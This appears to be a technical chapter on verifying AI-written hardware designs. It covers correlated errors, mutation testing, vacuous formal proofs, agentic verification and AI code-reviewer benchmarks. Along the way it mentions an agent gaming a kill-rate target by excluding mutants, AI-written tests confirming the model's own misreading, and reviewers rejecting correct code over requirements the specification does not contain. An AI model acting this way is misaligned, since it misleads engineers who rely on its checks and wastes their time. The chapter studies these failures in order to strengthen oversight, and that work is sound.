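### What a second check is worth

A short formula shows how much damage shared errors do. Let q be the probability that a block contains a fault. A share r of these faults is invisible to both of two checks, because whatever caused the fault also caused the blind spot. Of the remaining faults, the first check misses a fraction m1 and the second a fraction m2, independently of each other. The probability that a block is faulty and passes both checks is then:

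q[r + (1 − r)m1m2]

Shared faults all escape, while the others escape only if both checks miss them. For example, with the invented values q = 0.10 and m1 = m2 = 0.1, 100 of every 1,000 blocks are faulty and each check misses 10% of the faults that aren't shared. If r = 0, one faulty block escapes, a rate of 0.001. If r = 0.2, the 20 shared faults escape along with an average of 0.8 of the other 80, and the rate is 0.0208, about 21 times as high.

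Improving the checks hardly changes this result, because the 20 shared faults would escape even if both checks caught every fault they could detect. The second check also adds much less than it appears to. It cuts escapes from 10 to 1 when r = 0, but only from 28 to about 21 when r = 0.2.

A team can miss the problem if it measures each check separately. In the second case, each check misses 28% of all faults. Multiplying 0.28 by 0.28 predicts about 8 escapes per 1,000 blocks, well under half the true number.

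No published value of r appears to exist for AI-written RTL and AI-written tests. The best evidence comes from experiments on ordinary software, the first of which is forty years old.

### Programmers who worked apart made the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions by running them on many inputs and accepting the output wherever they matched. A testbench that contains its own model of the design works in much the same way. Both methods rely on separately written programs failing on different inputs.

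Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more, with a trusted version supplying the correct answers.

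Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the paper's statistics imply about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so having the same teacher does not explain these faults.

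One of the shared faults involved three points on a straight line. A program can detect this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

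They also suggested that compilers and tests tend to remove the faults that only one programmer makes and leave the shared ones. If so, r rises as a team's ordinary testing improves, because a growing proportion of the surviving faults are shared.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, by Knight and Leveson, accused some of them of misstating what the experimenters had done. A repetition with AI agents has since produced the same basic result.

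### Different models, similar errors

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the original entry test of 200 cases. In a million further tests, 27 of these programs never failed. The others failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

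Much of the overlap came from a mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle is enough. The mistake appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in different programming languages. The overlap could be calculated for 158 pairs of programs from different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, had no failures, so the choice of a second tool can matter a great deal.

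Ron and colleagues also tried every possible majority vote among three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, which they consider strong support for using several versions. But the worst result was still 419 failures, down from 10,469. The vote removed mistakes that one program made alone and kept those that two of the three shared, as the formula predicts.

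A single, much-studied specification may be unusual, and the models may have seen discussions of it in training. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that twelve models wrote in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The figure was 71.8% for boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, and the FIFO's fault is also a boundary case.

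Voting among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the improvement that voting would have brought if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

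The evidence conflicts on whether better models share fewer mistakes with other models. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their group overlapped less with the others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse in multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. Models from the same company also overlapped more. Across 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Code can fail in many more ways than a question with three wrong answers, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. Neither study tested RTL, and both used models that are now old.

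A team comparing two models for its own work needs a measure that separates silent failures from visible ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses one that would suit a design and its test. Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, the measure counts how often both give the same wrong answer. In the other pairs the answers differ, so a comparison would raise an alarm.

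Disagreement is therefore more useful evidence than agreement, which is weak. *SpecLens* (2026) generates several Verilog versions from one specification and looks for inputs on which they behave differently. A difference suggests that the specification is unclear, so SpecLens adds a constraint to settle the point. But if every version sets the FIFO's threshold at seven, the comparison will find no difference in the threshold.

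Automatic testbench checks can have the same weakness. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes CorrectBench, a system that generates several imperfect designs from the specification and uses them to judge an AI-written testbench. If most of those designs reflect the same misreading of the specification, a correct testbench will look faulty, and the system may wrongly change it.

### Assertions written before and after the RTL

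An AI tool that writes assertions can take the required behaviour from the specification or from the RTL. The RTL is convenient because it has exact signal names and timing, but it also contains the faults that the assertions are supposed to find.

A language model that reads faulty code may write an assertion that describes the fault as correct behaviour, and the assertion will then hold on that code. A case study in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) uses a full adder, which adds three bits and must produce a carry whenever at least two of them are 1. The faulty code has an AND where it needs an OR, so it carries only when the first two bits are both 1, and it gets 0 + 1 + 1 wrong. When the case study checked 14 generated assertions against correct RTL, the formal tool proved only five. *DeepAssert* (2025) gives the same warning about assertions that come from the RTL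 under test.

Assertions written before the RTL exists cannot copy its faults, but the specification may lack details they need. The FIFO's specification states when "almost full" must be high. It may not state whether the signal rises in the same cycle as the sixth write or in the next cycle, and it does not name internal signals. According to *From Indiscriminate to Targeted* (2026), assertions written from specifications alone tend to be coarse and to leave much of the design's behaviour unchecked.

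Zheng and colleagues conclude that a tool should use the RTL to settle implementation details but should not let it override the specification. They also warn that systems that merge both sources into one description of the design can carry an RTL error into the assertions. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with and without RTL on 83 designs. For each design, the model writes assertions once from the specification alone and once from the specification plus RTL with five planted faults. The correct RTL is used only to judge the answers. Several earlier benchmarks gave the model correct RTL, which no team has while it is still looking for bugs.

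Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, built a system that divides the two sources in this way. They started with 564 faults planted in four blocks of OpenTitan. OpenTitan's own tests exercised 68 of these faults and still passed. For example, the testbench for one block ignored any pulse whose period differed from the expected one, so it never reported a wrong period.

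Their system gives a language model the specification and a record of how every signal behaved during the passing tests, but not the RTL. The model reported the effects of 55 of the 68 faults. A second model then turned these reports into assertions, using part of the RTL to find signal names and the conditions under which each requirement applies. For 41 faults, an assertion failed on the faulty design and a formal tool proved the same assertion on the original.

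Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues designed their system to ask the model which behaviours do not match the specification. They avoid asking whether the observed behaviour is legal, because that invites the model to find a reading under which it is. A person who reviews AI-written RTL by reading the AI's explanation first may run the same risk.

The result is limited because the faults were planted and the final confirmation needed a correct design, which a real project would not have. But the experiment also shows that people's tests can miss faults, since all 68 got past a testbench that no AI agent had written to suit its own code. Independent tests protect a team from shared errors, but they still have to compare the right things.

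An assertion can miss a fault if it relies on the design's own signals. For example, an assertion that `almost_full` is high exactly when `count >= 6` has the right threshold, but it uses the design's own `count`. If `count` goes wrong when a read and a write happen together, `almost_full` follows the wrong value and the assertion still holds. A more independent assertion would use a separate count of the writes and reads at the FIFO's ports.

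### What each separation removes

Teams can separate a design from its checks in several ways, each of which removes a different shared cause of error. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, since no study has compared all six.

| Separation | Shared cause it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate context: the same model starts again from the specification | The finished code and the reasoning behind it | The model repeats its own misreading |
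| Different model | Habits peculiar to one model | Both models learned the same misconception |
| Different person | Habits common to language models | The wording misleads people too |
| Reference model from an independent source | The new reading of the specification, and expected values worked out by hand | The reference is wrong, or nobody tests the relevant input |
| Equivalence check against an accepted design | The same causes, plus the choice of test inputs | The accepted design contains the fault |
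| Proof against a property that a person has approved | The AI's reading of that requirement, plus the choice of test inputs | The person misread it, an assumption is false, or a property is missing |

Giving the tester a separate context is easy and worthwhile, but it helps little on its own. Nogueira and colleagues sampled programs separately from a single model, and voting among them gained only about a quarter of what it would have if the programs had been independent. Using a second model works better. In either case, the tester should receive the specification rather than the first model's summary of it, because a mistake in the summary, such as "fewer than two", would be passed on to the tester.

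A different person brings a different kind of experience, but only if that person reads the specification before looking at the AI's work. People can also make the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Unlike a second model, a person can ask the architect what "two or fewer" means and get a definitive answer.

A reference model is a separate, usually simpler, program that calculates what the design should output. It is strong evidence if an architect wrote it before the RTL existed, but not if the agent wrote it in Python just before the RTL, because it then contains the same threshold of seven as the RTL. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) takes its tests from a reference model and measures how well this works by the share of passing designs that are still wrong. A team can calculate the same figure from its own past projects if it knows which passing blocks later turned out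 to have bugs.

Reference models also avoid some errors in expected values. Shen and colleagues describe a case in which one language model wrote both a VHDL design and its testbench. The design was correct but kept failing because the testbench contained a wrong constant. The model corrected the constant in its third round of repairs, and the design then passed all 132 samples. A system that treated the testbench as correct would have rejected the design or changed it to match the error. Shen and colleagues recommend judging the design and the testbench separately. They add that calculated values help less with complex state machines, which often have no short, independent description.

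An equivalence check suits changes to a design that the team already trusts. If an agent makes the FIFO smaller, the check can show that the new version behaves like the old one for every input, and the result does not depend on how the agent interpreted the threshold. The check cannot find a fault that both versions contain, and it does not help with a new block.

The check in the last row is based on what the customer wanted, so it ranks above equivalence checking. It covers less, though, because the approved property applies only to the behaviour it describes, while equivalence checking applies to all of the outputs. A team that has the resources for both should use both.

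### A proof is only as independent as its property

Vendors often offer deterministic tools as the answer to unreliable AI. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* describes agents whose every decision is checked by the company's own engines, which it calls the "ground truth". In its example, an engineer asks the agent to measure the timing and power of a library of logic cells and leaves it to work overnight.

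The claim is reasonable for that task because the physics of the circuit, not the agent, determines how fast a cell switches. But only the specification determines the threshold of a FIFO. If an agent writes the property "almost full is high exactly when seven or more items are stored", a formal tool will correctly prove it for every input and state, but the chip will still lose data because seven is the wrong threshold.

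The formal tool is independent of the agent in one respect, because it calculates for itself whether the code satisfies the property. However, it takes the property and the assumptions as given. If the agent wrote these from a misreading of the specification, the tool can pass incorrect code even when its calculation is flawless.

A proof can also succeed because the property checks nothing. Suppose the agent writes that the signal must be high whenever more than eight items are stored. A correct eight-slot FIFO never holds nine, so the tool proves the statement without testing the signal. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues guard against this by using the formal tool to show that each assertion's starting condition can occur.

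An engineer who approves a property therefore needs to see the sentence in the specification, the property itself, and the assumptions of the proof. For the FIFO, it helps to also show the values on each side of the boundary. "Low at five items, high at six" is hard to misread and takes only seconds to compare with "two or fewer slots free".

### An authority that can reject the result

A check must also be able to stop the design. Architecture 2.0 calls this rejection authority, and its examples include compilers, simulators, formal tools, security rules and expert reviewers. The team has to know which check applies, what happens after a rejection, and where the rejection is recorded. A check is only advisory if an agent can edit it or a manager can pass the design without recording a reason.

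Each check can catch only certain kinds of error. A compiler can reject illegal code, and a timing tool can flag a circuit that is too slow, but neither will catch a wrong threshold, such as seven. For each important requirement, a team should be able to name the check that would fail if the AI had misunderstood it. A test that the same AI wrote does not count, because it may contain the same misunderstanding.

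Architecture 2.0 applies the independence requirement to systems in which one AI component writes, another criticises and a third verifies. The components' independence depends on whether they share training data, a model family, an objective, tools, evidence or human instructions, not on whether they have different names and prompts. Approval by several similar components is a consensus, and the book argues that the design must still face some other check that it could fail.

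It raises the same concern about AI features in verification software that rank the likely causes of failures or decide where to look next. These features can save a lot of work, but they leave part of the decision to a system that may have the same blind spots as the one that wrote the code. A team has to measure how often AI reviewers catch real faults and whether r is low.

### What separation costs

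There is a good case against complete separation. A tester who knows nothing about the RTL may use the wrong signal names, sample outputs in the wrong cycle, or miss an internal state that needs special attention. Such tests can fail even when the design is correct, and engineers have to investigate each failure. Reading the specification independently also produces more disagreements, some of which reveal design faults while others come from the tester's own mistakes.

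Full duplication is also expensive. Knight and Leveson expected few projects to pay for two or three complete versions of their software, and thought projects would more likely duplicate only the most critical functions. AI has made the extra versions much cheaper, as Ron and colleagues' 69 attempts show, but the stronger separations in the table mostly depend on people, whose work AI has not made cheaper.

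Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues offer a workable compromise with two rules. Test writers must always take the design's required behaviour from the specification. They may use the RTL to work out how to drive the design in a test, because a poorly chosen input can miss a fault but cannot make wrong behaviour count as right. An agent may therefore read the FIFO's code to learn how to fill the buffer to six items, but not to learn what the signal should then be.

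The formula can help decide where to spend limited time. With the earlier illustrative numbers, halving one check's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the escapes per 1,000 blocks from 20.8 to 20.4. Halving the proportion of shared faults from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces them to 10.9. If shared faults are that common, an hour spent on a second reading of the requirements may prevent more escapes than a week of extra simulation.

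Most blocks do not need the strongest separation for every check. Safety standards require more independence where the risk is higher, and a team can do the same within a block. In the FIFO, the agent can write the random traffic, the reset tests and the code that reports errors. Before the agent starts, the verification engineer reads the specification and writes down what "almost full" must be at five, six, seven and eight items. This takes a few minutes, and the agent's design later fails the check at six items.

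## How far can AI-written tests and AI reviewers be trusted?

The agent's part of the FIFO's testbench can pass faulty code (a false acceptance) or reject correct code (a false rejection). A false acceptance may let a fault reach the factory. A false rejection wastes an engineer's time, and after enough of them engineers stop reading the warnings.

An AI reviewer, a model that reads RTL and gives a verdict, can make the same two errors. Researchers can't measure either error rate on a new design, because nobody knows yet whether the design is correct, so they evaluate tests and reviewers on designs whose faults they already know.

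### Planting faults to test the tests

In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of a design that the team believes is correct, each with one small change, and runs the testbench on every copy. These copies are called mutants. A mutant that fails the testbench is "killed", and one that passes has "survived". The kill rate is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose a FIFO testbench checks "almost full" only at five and at eight stored items. Four mutants of `count >= 6` would give these results:

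| Mutant | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `count >= 5` | Signal rises one item early | Killed at five items |
| `count < 6` | Signal is inverted | Killed at five items |
| `count > 6` | Signal rises one item late | Survives, because nothing checks it at six items |
| `count > 5` | None, because the count is a whole number | Survives every possible test |

The third mutant shows the engineer which check to add. The fourth is an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original, so its survival does not count against the testbench. With the fourth mutant excluded, the kill rate is two out of three.

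Hand-written testbenches often do poorly on this measure. In Bhadra's audit of the RTLLM benchmark, the median kill rate was 74%. Testbenches for larger designs did worse, with a median of 100% for the third of designs with the fewest mutants and 61% for the third with the most. Teams should therefore compare AI-written tests with their existing tests, which may be far from perfect.

Assertions written by a model can catch a high share of planted faults (the kill rate) if the model gets feedback. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) had GPT-5.4 write assertions for seven designs and planted 20 faults per round. Whenever the kill rate was below 85%, their system gave the undetected faults to a language model, which strengthened the assertions. Six of the seven designs finished with kill rates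 between 90% and 100%.

The seventh, a memory controller, stayed at 36.8% after four rounds. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, some of its mutants changed timing in ways that had no visible effect within the clock cycles the proof explored. A low kill rate therefore doesn't always mean the assertions are weak, but the team still doesn't know whether these assertions would catch a real timing fault.

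A kill rate also loses its value when it becomes a target. Bhadra revised ten testbenches to reach a 95% kill rate, but seven still fell short when he corrected the scoring. Part of the apparent improvement had come from wrongly excluding surviving mutants as equivalent. An agent with the same target could do the same, so it should not decide which mutants count.

Even a perfect kill rate does not show whether the original design was right. The agent's FIFO has the wrong threshold, seven, and the agent's testbench also expects seven. The testbench therefore kills every mutant with a different threshold, including the correct one, which has a threshold of six. The same caution applies to the six good results above, because the model saw the RTL when it wrote its first assertions.

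### Covered but unchecked

A test catches a fault only if it exercises the faulty logic, the wrong value reaches a check, and that check expects the right value. Coverage mostly measures the first condition. Toggle coverage, for example, records whether each signal has switched in both directions. A test that fills and empties the FIFO gives the faulty line `count > 6` complete line and toggle coverage, even if nothing checks the signal at six items.

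*Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines this gap precisely. A coverage blind spot is a mutant that survives even though the test ran properly, passed the correct design, and reached at least 90% line coverage and 80% toggle coverage. A team can count its own blind spots to judge how far to trust its coverage figure.

AI agents are good at raising coverage. Vedantam (2026), in *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, built an agent that prompts Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a test for one uncovered situation at a time. The agent reads the coverage from the simulator's report and ignores the model's own account. The existing tests covered 92% of the planned situations for a FIFO with two clocks, 89% for a serial transmitter and 67% for a bridge between two on-chip buses. All 12 logged runs of the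 agent reached 100% within eight rounds, ten of them within four. One of the slower runs cost about 50 cents.

A test can bring the design into a situation without showing that the data was right there. Vedantam checked the data in only one AI-written test, which passed all 463 comparisons. The study also didn't compare the AI-written tests with ordinary random ones, so it can't show how much the model contributed.

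Its most useful finding concerns a human mistake: Vedantam's own testbench drove the FIFO's read side from the write side's clock. A separate monitor exposed this by comparing the data going into the FIFO with the data coming out, after the testbench had been in use for more than 50 days. *VeriBugBench* (2026) describes a related weakness in the testbenches of open-source projects, some of which repeat a narrow pattern of inputs and leave many faults unobserved.

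AI-written testbenches that judge a design also tend to make the dangerous mistake of passing a faulty one. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (2026) compares them with testbenches from a structured generator, which tries every combination of control signals for designs without memory. The two methods agreed in 91.4% of cases. In 236 of the other cases, only the structured testbench was right, and in 193 of those the AI-written one had passed a faulty design. The model had up to five rounds to improve each testbench, while the generator needed one pass and was 720 times faster. For small blocks with few control signals, trying every combination is the better choice.

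### Test plans that never became valid tests

Xiao and colleagues studied whether a model writes better security tests when its instructions mention security. Their benchmark, SecTB-RTL, has 31 small designs derived from HardSecBench, with four planted security faults in each, such as a missing permission check or a lock that software can undo. Before using each of the 124 faulty versions, or mutants, they confirmed with a formal tool that it behaved differently from the original design, and found a legal sequence of inputs that exposed the fault.

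The models had to write each test plan as a list of steps in a fixed format (set an input, wait some clock cycles, check an output). Ordinary software would then turn the plan into a testbench. Testing three model variants with four kinds of instructions on 31 designs, five times each, took 1,860 requests. The model provider's service accepted 1,857 of the responses as correctly formatted, but only nine passed the checks of the software that had to run them.

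The software enforced a rule about resetting the circuit that the models had not been given. Xiao and colleagues had tried out the format with a sample plan that also broke the rule, but their trial ended before the step that would have rejected it. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence of how well models write tests. Scoring every invalid plan as a failure would mainly have measured the researchers' own mistake, and scoring only the nine valid plans would have left a tiny sample selected by that mistake. The researchers published the numbers as an incident and drew no conclusion about the models or the instructions.

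Their rule for such cases is to "fail closed", which means that a failed check never counts as evidence, and if the measuring system fails, nobody may draw conclusions from its results. Chip teams need this rule for everyday tests. If the FIFO's testbench crashes before its first comparison, it reports no mismatches, and a script that only counts mismatches will record a pass. Under a fail-closed rule, the script records a pass only if the testbench ran to the end and made the expected number of comparisons.

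A team can also catch a mistake like the missing reset rule before it matters by running one known good design and one known faulty design through the entire flow and checking that the good one passes and the faulty one fails. Xiao and colleagues add that the team should test the exact saved file it will use later, because a conversion or repair along the way can change the file.

One result of the study is still usable. A simple program that used a hand-written template and no AI caught 36 of the 124 faults with tests of 32 steps, 75 with 64 steps and 78 with 128. Going from 64 to 128 steps caught only three more faults, so longer general-purpose tests will probably not find the rest. An AI test writer that catches fewer than 78 of these faults with 128 steps would be worse than the template.

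### Empty proofs

A formal proof can also check nothing if the assertion's condition can never occur, such as an eight-slot FIFO holding more than eight items. Engineers call such a proof vacuous.

Empty proofs are common in AI-written assertions. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* reports that 244 of the 905 assertions written by two systems, each for two designs, were empty (27%). Some were empty because the model had used signal names that do not exist in the RTL, so the condition never became true. Formal coverage was still between 70% and 86%, partly because the empty assertions had inflated it.

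Real proofs can also leave most of a design unexamined. In another case study from the same article, a model received a deliberately vague specification of a four-bit adder and wrote eight assertions. The formal tool proved all eight, but together they covered only 7.5% of the design.

Assumptions can also let faulty code pass a proof. If an agent assumes that the sender never writes once the FIFO holds five items, the FIFO never reaches six. The faulty line `count > 6` then satisfies the correct assertion, because the signal should be low in every state that remains. Limiting the length of the search can hide the fault too. With one write per cycle, an empty FIFO needs six cycles to reach six items, so a search that stops after five cannot find the fault. Krishnamurthy and colleagues searched 15 cycles for a FIFO and 500 for the memory controller.

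Engineers can detect empty proofs with a cover property, which makes the formal tool search for a run in which some situation occurs, such as the FIFO holding six items. If the tool finds no such run, either the proof about six items was empty or the search was too short. Zheng and colleagues recommend generating assumptions, assertions and cover properties together for this reason. This check takes little effort and needs no AI, so a team can require it for every assertion that an agent writes.

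### Agents in formal verification

Some agents now carry out most of the formal verification process. *Saarthi for AGI* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) describes Infineon's Saarthi, which writes a verification plan and the assertions, corrects syntax errors, runs the formal tool and adds assertions where coverage is low. The syntax agent can attempt a repair five times. If the agents cannot explain a failed proof in three rounds, an engineer takes over.

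Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when the agents continue on their own. Five designs went through all five rounds with GPT-5:

| Design | Assertions, first and fifth round | Share proved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive block | 59 and 233 | 81% and 90% | 81% and 73% |
| Memory scheduler | 35 and 37 | 40% and 44% | 56% and 55% |
| AXI4-Lite bus interface | 104 and 232 | 63% and 60% | 45% and 49% |
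| Digital filter | 53 and 203 | 81% and 80% | 73% and 64% |
| Floating-point multiplier | 126 and 264 | 62% and 59% | 65% and 82% |

Only the multiplier gained much coverage. On the automotive block, the agents wrote four times as many assertions and a larger share of them were proved, but coverage fell by eight percentage points. The article's text still lists this block among the steady improvements, and a manager who saw only the number of proved assertions would have drawn the same conclusion.

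Help from an engineer raised coverage more than repeated runs did. When an engineer gave GPT-5 specific guidance after its first attempt, coverage rose on all six designs in the study, by 2 to 28 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues recommend one unattended run, followed by work with an engineer. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better alone. Tran (2026), in *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, tested several agents on a related task, repairing RTL and then proving the repair correct. The agents reliably repaired one of six designs. Causes of failure included empty results and ambiguous specifications.

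The share of proved assertions is also a poor target for an agent, because an unproved assertion may be wrong or may be failing because of a bug in the design. Zheng and colleagues warn that a system that searches for provable assertions may end up with weak or empty ones.

Agents do better when people write the property and the AI only helps to prove it. To prove that something never happens, a formal tool usually looks for an invariant, a set of facts that are true at the start, remain true after every clock cycle, and together rule out the forbidden event. Such facts are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a Princeton system in which a language model reads the RTL and suggests facts, and a solver checks each one before the proof may use it.

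The example has two copies of a controller with slightly different inputs, and the property is that both copies finish at the same time. The conventional method suggested that the lowest bit of one copy's state is always 0, which is true after one cycle but false later. The model suggested that both copies are always in the same state, which is true throughout and explains why they finish together.

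The system solved 10 of 14 difficult proofs within an hour each, including four that three other tools all failed to solve. A bad suggestion wastes computing time but cannot make a false property pass. The property still has to be right, though. *Pre-QED* (2026), which covers software libraries, argues that now that agents can write machine-checked proofs, the bottleneck has moved from proving something to deciding what to prove.

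### Reviewers that read the code

Review by a language model is attractive because it needs no testbench and takes seconds. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measures most directly how well it works. The benchmark has 114 pairs of Verilog modules, each with a correct and a faulty version of one design. In 97 pairs the faulty version is a real failure of a Qwen2.5-Coder model, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted the fault by hand. The reviewer sees the specification and one of the two modules, without knowing which, and can call it correct, call it buggy or abstain. It cannot run any tools.

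Mahmud tested 12 models in November 2026:

| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 84.2% |
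| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. The share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% to 59%, and this accounts for most of the difference in how useful the models are as reviewers. GPT-4.1 does very well in the first column, which shows the share of faulty modules accepted, but rejecting every module would have done at least as well on that measure.

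Reviewers rejected correct code for a few recurring reasons. Some misapplied the rules of Verilog. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, rejected a correct multiplier on the mistaken grounds that shifting a four-bit number would lose the upper bits, although Verilog first widens the number to fit its eight-bit destination. Others rejected code for not meeting delay or reset requirements that were not in the specification, or for using legal SystemVerilog.

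Some of the reviewers' apparent errors came from the benchmark. All 12 reviewers rejected one module that the benchmark counts as correct, and Mahmud found that the module contradicts the table in its specification, which the benchmark's testbench had missed. Six other pairs were excluded because the "faulty" module failed only through quirks of the simulator. Including them would have doubled the number of missed bugs.

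Planted faults were easier to find than real ones. On 42 designs that had both kinds, the 12 models together missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the planted one in 9 of 504. A planted fault usually changes one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake sits in code that looks plausible throughout. A team that tests a reviewer only on planted faults will therefore overestimate the reviewer, so the team should also test it on bugs from its own past projects.

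### Votes, reasons and explanations

Asking the same model several times does not help. Mahmud took the majority verdict from five answers by each of three models. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 percentage points, because a model's five answers all agreed on about 93% of the modules. The models repeated their mistakes, much as programs written by one model did in the voting experiments on ordinary software.

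Comparing two different models works better. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of those. A team could focus its effort on simulating the nine modules where the models disagreed.

The order of the verdict and the reasoning also matters. By default, the models gave a verdict before their reasoning, and in 15 cases the reasoning reached the opposite conclusion after the verdict was already on record. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, but asking for it afterward did not help. Accuracy changed little for models that already reason at length before answering.

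Two of the three models that improved most also missed more bugs, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false acceptances rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's false acceptances rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. The third model, Gemma 4, rejected far fewer correct modules without missing more bugs. A team that changes a reviewer's instructions has to measure both error rates again.

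An AI reviewer can correctly reject a faulty module but give the wrong reason. Across all 1,309 correct detections of faulty modules, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Llama correctly explained only 41% of the faulty modules, although it flagged 74%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the explanations without seeing which model had written them. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements, and a person checked the explanations that the models had marked as false. All three models were also among the 12 reviewers, and the two judges rated explanations from their own model families more favourably. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module whose reset was wrong, but they blamed a legal piece of SystemVerilog and never mentioned the reset. An engineer who looked into that complaint would find nothing wrong and might approve the module.

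When AI reviewers answer briefly, their stated confidence is no better a guide to whether they are right. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and was wrong on about a fifth of the 228.

### From error rates to alarms

Half of the benchmark's modules are faulty, which is far more than in most real projects. Suppose a company has 1,000 modules and 5% of them contain a bug, so 50 are faulty and 950 are correct. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same false acceptance rate of 3.5%, and their results would be:

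| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules flagged | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Correct modules flagged | 275 of 950 | 17 of 950 |
| All alarms | 323 | 65 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 74% |

If each false alarm took 20 minutes to check, an engineer would spend about 92 hours on GPT-5.4's and about six on Claude Haiku's. Both reviewers would miss about two bugs.

The general formula uses p for the share of modules that are faulty, a for the false acceptance rate and r for the false rejection rate. The share of alarms that are real is then:

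p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r]

As p falls, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. If only 1% of the modules are faulty, real bugs account for 35% of Claude Haiku's alarms and 3% of GPT-5.4's. An AI reviewer is therefore less useful later in a project, after other checks have removed most of the bugs. The remaining bugs are probably also harder to spot. On the 22 most difficult pairs in the benchmark, both models missed more than 13% of the faults.

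By the same calculation, having GPT-4.1 reason first would remove about 375 of 559 false alarms but let through between three and four more bugs. That may be a good trade if simulation follows, but not if the review is the last check.

These figures are estimates from a small sample. Each model reviewed 114 faulty modules, so a 3.5% miss rate is four modules, and the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%. The modules have 6 to 134 lines, and most come from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training. The results therefore can't predict how a reviewer would do on a large design, where many faults lie in the connections between blocks. The study also didn't test people on the same modules, or reviewers that can run a simulator and could rule out many false alarms themselves.

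### Which uses the evidence supports

The best-supported use of AI is to make suggestions that another tool can fully check. A model can propose statements to help with a proof, because the solver rejects the false ones. It can also write inputs meant to put a design into untested situations, because the simulator records whether the design reached them. For the FIFO, an agent may find the sequence of reads and writes that leaves exactly six items stored, but the expected value of "almost full" at that point should come from the engineer's list.

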